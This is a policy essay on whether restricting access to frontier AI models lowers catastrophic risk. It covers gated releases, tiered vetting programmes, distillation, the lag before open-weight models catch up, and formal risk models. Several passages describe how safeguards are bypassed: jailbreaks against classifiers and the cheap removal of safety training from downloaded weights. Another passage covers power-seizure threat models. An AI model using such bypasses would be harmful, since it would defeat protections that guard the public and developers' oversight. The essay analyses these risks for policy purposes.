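# Does Limiting Who Can Use Frontier AI Models Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

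## What does it mean to limit access to a frontier model?

Limiting access to an AI model means deciding who may use it and on what terms. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others sell access to any customer who signs up. In a gated release, the developer or a government approves each user first, and everyone else gets either no access or a more restricted version. People who favour gating the most capable models usually argue that risk grows with the number of people and organisations that have them, since any new user might be malicious or careless. How far that holds depends on what a restriction takes away, from whom, and the kind of catastrophe being considered.

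Developers have limited access to their models since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by today's standards, for fear of misuse and released it in stages over nine months. The issue became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's researchers had tried to use an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to produce working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) for the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. With Mythos Preview they succeeded 181 times. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted these figures on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release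 is also good publicity, but thought the caution was warranted in this case.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these were eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had comparable tools.

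On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these partners could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Reuters reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 software flaws by October.

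In these first months, access depended on selection and persuasion. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the model while the company was still working on a formal application programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations with public responsibilities did not always get access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April CISA, the US agency that helps to defend banks and power plants against cyberattack, had no access, although some other government agencies did. By June, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had reportedly gained access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

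Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits access, through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) explains the scheme's premise that defenders should get advanced tools broadly, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards.

### Frontier models, actors and levels of access

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Regulators have tried to define the category by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model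 (MAIAM)*, consider such thresholds coarse because developers keep learning to get more capability from the same computation. They would rather rely on direct tests of what a model can do in biology, chemistry and hacking. The choice of measure matters for any limit on access, because a model that can help design a weapon can still do so a year later, when it is well behind the frontier.

An actor is a person, company, state body or other group that can decide independently how to use a model. A bank with 300,000 staff counts as one actor if it actually controls how they use the model. The number of approved organisations is therefore a poor guide to how many people can send requests to the model.

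Levels of access to a model differ in how much the user can get out of it and how much the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

| Level of access | Example | What the actor can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results only | Clients of a security firm that uses a Claude model on their behalf | Read reports and install repaired code, without ever prompting the model | Monitor the firm or cut it off |
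| Service with safeguards | Claude Fable 5, open to any customer | Use the model freely outside the blocked fields | Monitor use, change safeguards, close accounts |
| Service with some safeguards lifted | Claude Mythos 5, for approved organisations | Use capabilities that the public version blocks | The same, and set conditions on the customer's own security |
| Possession of the weights | Any model that its developer has published for download | Run, alter and copy the model offline | Nothing, as far as that copy is concerned |

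The largest step in the table is the one to possessing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests, quickly repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that the company loses these controls over each copy once it is downloaded. The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Researchers have also removed such training from a closed model, through a service that let customers adjust it with their own examples, but there the provider can notice and shut the customer out.

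### One model in two versions

In the spring, users had either full access to Mythos Preview or none. That changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to the members of Project Glasswing.

The safeguards on Fable 5 consist largely of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen each exchange. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, but more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no switch, and in those sessions the public version performed about as well as the restricted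 one. The current versions also performed similarly on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.2, and attributes the difference to the safeguards.

The split let Anthropic withhold particular abilities and sell the rest. Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". The version with fewer safeguards remained limited to about 200 organisations.

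That boundary depends on how well the classifiers work. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, gains a higher level of access without anyone's approval. When nobody tried to evade them, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default.

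The arrangement has lasted except for a suspension of almost three weeks, which followed a US government order described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to all users and that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

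### How vetting works now

Applications for security work go through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic rebuilt on 6 October 2026 and described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules as of early December.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals, including independent researchers and people who hunt for flaws to collect rewards, can get it. An individual applicant describes the work, shows a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

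Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it covers writing exploits. Applicants must show a track record, for instance with professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test. They must also attest that they carry out background checks, use only devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic. No more than 75 people per organisation may use it. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, and has a limit of 25 people per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

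An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives some of the grounds for refusing access. Anthropic turns down organisations whose identity or business it cannot confirm, and it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. It is warier of organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because of the higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. After approval, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

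These conditions go well beyond a credit-card check, but some are enforced more strictly than others. Software enforces some of them by keeping a customer's workspace inactive until its settings comply. Others, such as the background checks, rely on the applicant's word. Monitoring is also incomplete, because organisations already exempt from data retention may keep that exemption for internal use. The members of Project Glasswing, about 200 organisations, moved into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, without needing new approval for current models. Anthropic had chosen them before it published any criteria for the tier, whereas it now tells most infrastructure operators that the lowest tier suits them.

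Access has also become much wider since April, when only a few dozen institutions could use a Mythos model. An individual researcher with a paid subscription can now apply to use one with its safeguards relaxed for defensive work. Since August, others have been able to use Mythos 5 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, as Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

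### What "fewer actors" can mean

Anthropic's decisions show that "fewer actors" can mean fewer users of any kind, fewer holders of a version with safeguards lifted, fewer holders of the weights, or fewer developers. A policy that shrinks one of these groups may leave the others unchanged.

Cutting the number of users, as Anthropic did in April, is the bluntest option because it shuts out legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants help with its billing software, along with would-be attackers. One advantage over the later arrangement is that it does not depend on classifiers, since people without access to a model cannot jailbreak it.

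The split in June greatly increased the number of users while restricting the version with fewer safeguards to 200 approved organisations. If the classifiers work, other users gain little dangerous ability and still get most of the benefit. If the classifiers fail, anyone who knows how to bypass them has the dangerous abilities too.

Neither decision gave the weights to a new party. The number of parties holding them stays low because the developer doesn't publish them and protects them against theft. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos 5 would bypass the tiers, identity checks and monitoring, and no later change of policy could undo the loss.

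Limiting access to its own model gives a company the least control over the number of developers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Reducing the number of developers would take laws, treaties or control over the supply of chips. Access to a model can still affect who develops the next one, because a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Any paying customer could therefore help a new developer catch up, which is why Fable's classifiers look for distillation as well as hacking.

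### Three routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting failure of vital systems or an illegitimate seizure of power. Cybercrime may cost the world around $500 billion a year by Anthropic's rough estimate, but the damage is spread over many separate incidents, and a policy could prevent much of it with little effect on the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe could come about in three ways, and excluding users affects each one differently.

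One route to catastrophe is deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Limiting access directly reduces this risk if it excludes the dangerous users and they cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. Biology is the clearer path to mass death, and it is debatable whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe in this sense, even though hacking prompted most of the access limits of 2026. Anthropic has also grown more worried about biology. It tested Mythos-class models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models beat specialised software without specific training for the task. Partly for that reason, Fable 5 at first redirected most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model.

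Another route is accident, including misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. Limiting who can use a model does much less to prevent this, because vetting customers doesn't change the model's tendencies. In Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and the company expects the same of Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. Vetting can still affect how often the model runs, what it is connected to and how attentively people supervise it, and a small group of professionals may well be more careful than the general public. But these professionals look after grids, banks and operating systems, and they work with some of the safeguards off. A mistake by the model could do more damage there than in everyday use, so limiting access does not necessarily reduce the chance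 of disaster.

The remaining route is for a company, a government or a faction within either to use a model it controls to take or entrench power illegitimately. Limiting outsiders' access cannot prevent this, because those who control the model already have access. It could increase the danger if it leaves everyone else unable to match them or notice what they are doing. The verification programme requires Anthropic's customers to prove their identity and accept monitoring, and they can lose access, but it does not govern what Anthropic does with its own models.

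## Why would fewer actors mean less risk?

Three formal models support the belief that risk grows with the number of actors. A survival model assigns each actor a small yearly chance of causing disaster and adds up the chances. The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning actors who misjudge what is safe, and a race model concerns developers who skimp on precautions to finish ahead of one another. All three predict less risk with fewer actors under some conditions, but they count different actors, and in each model different conditions can cancel or even reverse the benefit.

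### Adding up the chances

Sotos (2018) set out the survival model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a society can last once many people are able to destroy it. The model has only two parameters: E, the number of actors who control a means of ending civilisation, and P, the probability that any one of them sets it off in a given year, on purpose or by accident. In the basic version, E and P stay constant, every actor has the same P and acts independently, and the first trigger ends civilisation. The same mathematics works for any catastrophe that is defined consistently.

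The chance that one actor gets through a year without causing the catastrophe is 1 − P. For E independent actors these chances multiply, so the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − P)<sup>E</sup> over one year and (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup> over y years. The median survival time is the y for which the second expression equals one half, which is ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is about 0.7/(EP) years.

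Suppose 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The median time until a catastrophe is then about 700 years, and the chance of one within a century is 9.5%. If only 50 of them keep the capability, the median rises to about 14,000 years and the chance within a century drops to 0.5%. In its simplest form, the argument for limiting access is that the yearly risk falls in proportion to the number of actors.

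However, the median depends only on the product of E and P. If P rose twentyfold among the remaining 50, the median would return to 700 years. P could rise that much without anyone becoming more reckless, because the approved actors are often organisations with many staff. If 50 firms each let 75 people use a model, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, and each person carries the same one-in-a-million chance, then each firm has a P of 75 in a million. Together, the 50 firms would be nearly four times as dangerous as the 1,000 individuals they replaced. Good supervision would lower that figure, and disloyal or coerced insiders would raise it.

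Nobody has measured P, so the years in these examples are only illustrations. E is a little easier to estimate. Sotos set a rough ceiling on the number of people who could exploit some future genetic technique by counting those who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were more than 1.5 million, of whom about 180,000 had written five or more. If 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a yearly P of one in ten million, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1% in about ten years. With a million such people, keeping the chance below 1% over ten years would require a yearly P below one in a billion, which Sotos thought might be impossible given human nature.

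An actor counts toward E only if they have everything needed to make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos put E for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the basic designs are fairly well known. Access to an AI model therefore adds someone to E only if the model supplies the last thing they lack. Removing that access makes no difference if the person already had everything without the model, or if they have no laboratory and no prospect of getting one.

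### When some actors are more dangerous than others

The basic model's least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same P, and Sotos notes that an extended version could give each group its own values. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 actors have a yearly P of one in ten million, and the other ten have a P of one in ten thousand. Those ten then account for 91% of the total risk, so the effect of restricting access depends far more on which actors lose it than on how many do.

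| Policy | Actors left | Yearly risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 0.110% | none |
| Remove 950 of the safer actors | 50 | 0.100% | 9% |
| Remove the ten dangerous actors | 990 | 0.010% | 91% |
| Keep 50 actors chosen by lottery | 50 | 0.005% on average | 95% on average |

Removing 950 of the safer actors raises the median survival time from about 630 years to 690. Removing the ten dangerous ones raises it to 7,000 years, and almost everyone keeps access. Screening has to be very good to achieve this, though, because missing one of the ten doubles the remaining risk.

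The lottery does best on average because it excludes dangerous and safe actors in equal proportion, though about 40% of draws would leave at least one dangerous actor in the group. So a short list helps most when nobody can tell the dangerous actors from the safe ones. Developers, however, start with well-known companies and public bodies. If those were the safer actors anyway, a list of 50 could be much less selective than it looks. The reduction in risk depends on whether the list excludes the dangerous actors. If a single actor is certain to use the weapon, P is 1, and shortening the list makes no difference unless it removes that actor.

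### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

Sotos's P combines malice, carelessness and bad luck. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that having more actors can be dangerous even when all of them mean well. The paper considers an initiative that affects everyone and that any one of several actors can carry out alone. Publishing a model's weights is an example, since one holder can do it even if all the others decide not to. Each actor wants to go ahead only if the initiative does more good than harm, but can only estimate its net benefit. The most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the more actors there are, the further above the truth that estimate tends to be. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the item.

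In the model, the initiative has a true value V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N actors perceives V* plus an independent random error. When V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if its error is larger than −V*, because its estimate is then above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor avoids this mistake with probability F(−V*), and all N avoid it with probability F(−V*)<sup>N</sup>. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − F(−V*)<sup>N</sup>.

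If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, the harm is about the size of a typical error. F(1) is then 0.841, so a lone actor goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 49.9% with four actors, 57.8% with five and 96.8% with 20.

Cutting the number of actors from 20 to five still leaves the harmful initiative more likely than not to go ahead. Cutting it from 1,000 to 50 multiplied the survival time by 20 in Sotos's model, but it makes almost no difference here, because the chance that at least one of the 50 goes ahead is still above 99.9%. The same cut helps a great deal if the harm is easier to recognise, lowering the chance from 74% to 6.5% at a V* of −3. So for dangers that reasonable people dispute, a group has to be tiny before its size offers much protection.

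Which actors to count depends on the act. Only those who hold a model's weights can publish them, so the number of customers doesn't affect that risk. But any of the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's most permissive tier could decide alone to publish a working exploit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to developers, the least cautious of whom may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

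Changing how a group makes decisions can also reduce the risk. In the example, the chance of a mistake is 57.8% when each of the five actors can act alone. It would fall to 15.9% if they left the decision to one of them, and to 3.1% if they took a majority vote, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. This is an argument for having more people decide by vote whether to release a model.

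The curse also works in reverse, when each of several actors can block something good. If any one of five reviewers can turn down an applicant, and they make errors of the same size, they will reject 57.8% of applicants whose access would be worth +1. A developer that adds more vetoes to its approval process will keep out more of the dangerous users and more of the useful ones.

### Do people allow for the curse?

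Careful actors can protect themselves without consulting anyone. An actor's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and in that case everyone else has presumably seen discouraging evidence. The actor should therefore require a higher estimate of an initiative's value than a lone actor would need. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the thresholds for initiatives whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should go ahead when the estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

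At that bar, the chance that one of four actors carries out the harmful initiative drops from 49.9% to 8.8%. The added caution does little harm, since an initiative worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. But every actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to follow the same rule, and the authors doubted that people could usually do this.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some were policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers or judges who responded to scenarios, and others were members of the public who played games for money. Participants tended to act whenever their own information made an initiative look slightly better than the alternative, although others might have known more. They were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome, but this reluctance was usually too weak to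 stop them from acting too often. It did reduce the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

One of the games shows how this depends on group size. A prize is in one of two boxes, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, built a simulation of the game and fitted it to the experimental data. With a prize of one cent, members of a group of three insist on box B once a hint favoring it is about 76% reliable on average, close to the optimal threshold of 75%. In a group of 50, their threshold is still about 77%, although the optimum is 97%. Raising the prize to a dollar raises their threshold by about four percentage points, whatever the size of the group.

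If professionals facing catastrophic stakes behave the same way, cutting a group to three or four would leave fewer people who could make the mistake, and each would be about as careful as the situation required. A group of several hundred would get neither benefit. A game played for a dollar is weak evidence about catastrophic stakes, though the scenario studies with professionals found a similar pattern.

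### Has unilateral action usually been good?

Many people in history were right to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that a rule of deferring to the group might not have had good effects in the past. Under that rule, Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, because most colleagues with the same clearance presumably opposed leaking them. An earlier version of the paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) admitted that the rule seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing.

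The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives more examples of people who did good by acting on their own judgment, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that people already face enough pressure to conform, from lost promotions to prison, and that a general principle of deference would slow progress everywhere. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but argues that most people understand the harms there and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

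Petrov is an awkward example because he averted a disaster by holding back. His case supports giving many people the power to stop a launch, not the power to start one. The claim about weapons technology is also too confident. One team synthesised the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Lewis and colleagues cite this as a step that other researchers might have declined to take over biosecurity concerns.

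Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies to the historical objection. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The curse may also have done good by offsetting excessive respect for authority, but that would be a poor reason to rely on it now that science rewards originality. The 2013 version adds that the successes may all have depended on one long bet that science and innovation would turn out well. That bet could still end in a catastrophe that outweighs the gains so far.

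Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that many institutions already catch the errors of optimists. A chemist who proposes a doubtful malaria drug does no harm, because later trials test for side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI belonged to all three. This supports tight control over steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The case is weaker for a service that a developer can monitor and switch off.

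### Races between developers

In a race, an extra actor can make all the others less careful, an effect that both models so far leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

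A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point, and μ is the largest possible difference in skill between teams, measured in the same points. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions is enough to make up for any difference in skill, while if μ is 5 the more skilful team usually wins anyway.

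The mathematics is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being unsafe.

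If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team wins. It takes risks only if its capability x is below k = e(n − 1) + 1, in which case its safety level is x/k. The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is less than k, and k<sup>n</sup>/((n + 1)μ<sup>n</sup>) otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. It takes full precautions if the gap between their capabilities is at least e, and otherwise chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e.

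With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning, five teams are always more dangerous than two. When skill matters more, the effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, extra teams add no risk as long as enmity times the number of teams (en) is no greater than μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. If they know only their own capability, more teams can make the race safer, since only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. At this level of enmity, five teams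 become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. If every team's capability is public, an extra team always adds risk because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. This case is probably the closest to the current race, in which developers publish test results and can try one another's products, though they don't see one another's unreleased models.

Later work complicates the role of information more than the role of the number of actors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are never more dangerous than teams that know something. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which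 hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. It also cites support for the original worry about the number of actors from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

None of this directly supports limiting who may use a model. The n in the race model is the number of developers, and a company can hardly reduce it by turning away customers. Exclusion might make the race worse by leaving rivals further behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate money, but raised the player's own risk. The experiment and an accompanying model traced unsafe choices to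 early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer would impose much of the harm on others and so might be even less careful.

The race model also assumes that the danger ends when somebody wins. In this model, a lone developer has no reason to skimp on safety, and its success counts as a success for everyone. The model leaves out what a winning company or government might do with its advantage.

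### What the models take for granted

The case for limiting access rests on four assumptions that only evidence can test.

The models of Sotos and of Bostrom and colleagues assume that actors are independent sources of danger. If all the actors run the same AI model, and it has a flaw that would make every copy fail in the same year, the total risk is close to that of a single actor. In the example with a P of one in a million, the yearly risk would be about one in a million with either 1,000 actors or 50, so excluding 950 would not reduce it. Shared errors of judgement weaken the unilateralist's curse in the same way. Independence is more plausible for deliberate misuse, since one person's wish to do harm usually has little to do with another's, although attackers can copy one another.

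The argument assumes that P stays constant, meaning that excluding some actors doesn't make the rest more dangerous. They could become more dangerous if they get versions with fewer safeguards, attract more thieves and spies, or connect the model to more important systems. They could also become safer, because a developer can supervise 50 customers more closely than 1,000. It is uncertain whether P would rise or fall, and in Sotos's formula a change in P matters as much as a change in the number of actors.

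**All the calculations so far assume that excluded actors would have done nothing to reduce risk.** But some of them are defenders who would have lowered the risk from others. In the example with ten dangerous actors, the 950 safer ones cause so little risk that excluding them increases total risk if their work would have cut the danger from the ten by just 10%.

**Effective exclusion.** An actor who loses access to one model but can use an equivalent one still counts towards E. So does anyone who obtains a copy of the weights. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that authorities might still be able to stop dangerous weights from spreading if a developer had shared them with a limited group, but verifying that nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult.

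The number of capable actors can also grow while a restriction is in force. Sotos calculated that if E grows by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years shrinks to about 190. AI capabilities probably spread much faster, judging by Anthropic's June forecast about its competitors. If E doubled every year and P stayed at one in a million, the median would be about nine years starting from 1,000 actors and 13 years starting from 50, so a twentyfold cut in access would add about four years.

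## How long can restriction keep a capability from others?

Limiting access to a model reduces the number of capable actors only until others catch up. The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it becomes available to others. Recent estimates of this lag for hacking range from four to seven months.

### How a capability spreads

Rival developers can reach the same capability on their own. AI companies publish many of their methods, researchers move between companies, and training methods improve, so the same result takes less computing power over time. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, trained its model GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This kind of training needs tasks that a computer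 can mark, for instance by checking whether an exploit ran, and it can work without anyone else's model. Z.ai considered the model dangerous enough to hold back its weights for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model first.

A rival that catches up but keeps its model closed can still choose who uses it. Publishing the weights, as Z.ai then did, gives the capability to anyone who can buy or rent the hardware. The hardware needed also shrinks over time. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance after a year or less.

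People who had to wait for an open-weight model may even pay less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12. Thieves and disloyal insiders can shorten the wait further by taking the restricted model itself.

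### Distillation

A developer can also catch up by distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of prompts and training its own model on the answers. The answers can include worked solutions and long sequences of actions that would otherwise take a lot of trial and error to find. The developer's model can learn only the abilities that show up in the answers, and it must already be good enough to learn them.

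On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

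The most interesting evidence is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar work. That would fit how Anthropic sells its models, because the public Claude Fable 5 passes hacking questions to a weaker model, which leaves a distiller little hacking ability to copy. But the results would look the same if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and also alleged that it had access to advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips. Such chips would have helped Moonshot with or without distillation.

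How much a developer can slow its rivals by restricting access depends on how they catch up. If they rely mainly on distillation, the developer slows them most by not selling access to its model, and next most by blocking dangerous answers. If they could develop the capability independently almost as fast, turning customers away delays them only slightly.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most measurements of the lag take an open model's score and look for when a proprietary model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from then until the open model's weights were released, using scores on a general index and only publicly available proprietary models. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 64 days earlier. The lag grows daily until a better open model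 appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in hacking is wider. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The scores came from Epoch AI's cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits.

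The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because they measure different abilities. In May, Epoch AI's general index showed an average lag of only four months, which is shorter than the lag Epoch found for hacking. Timing also explains some of the difference, because Barry's figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on individual hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must plan and carry out many steps in order, the lag was nearly seven months. AISI gave less weight to the second result, which came from a smaller set of tests. It had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

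Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A short lag on a public benchmark may therefore make a dangerous ability seem to have spread faster than it has.

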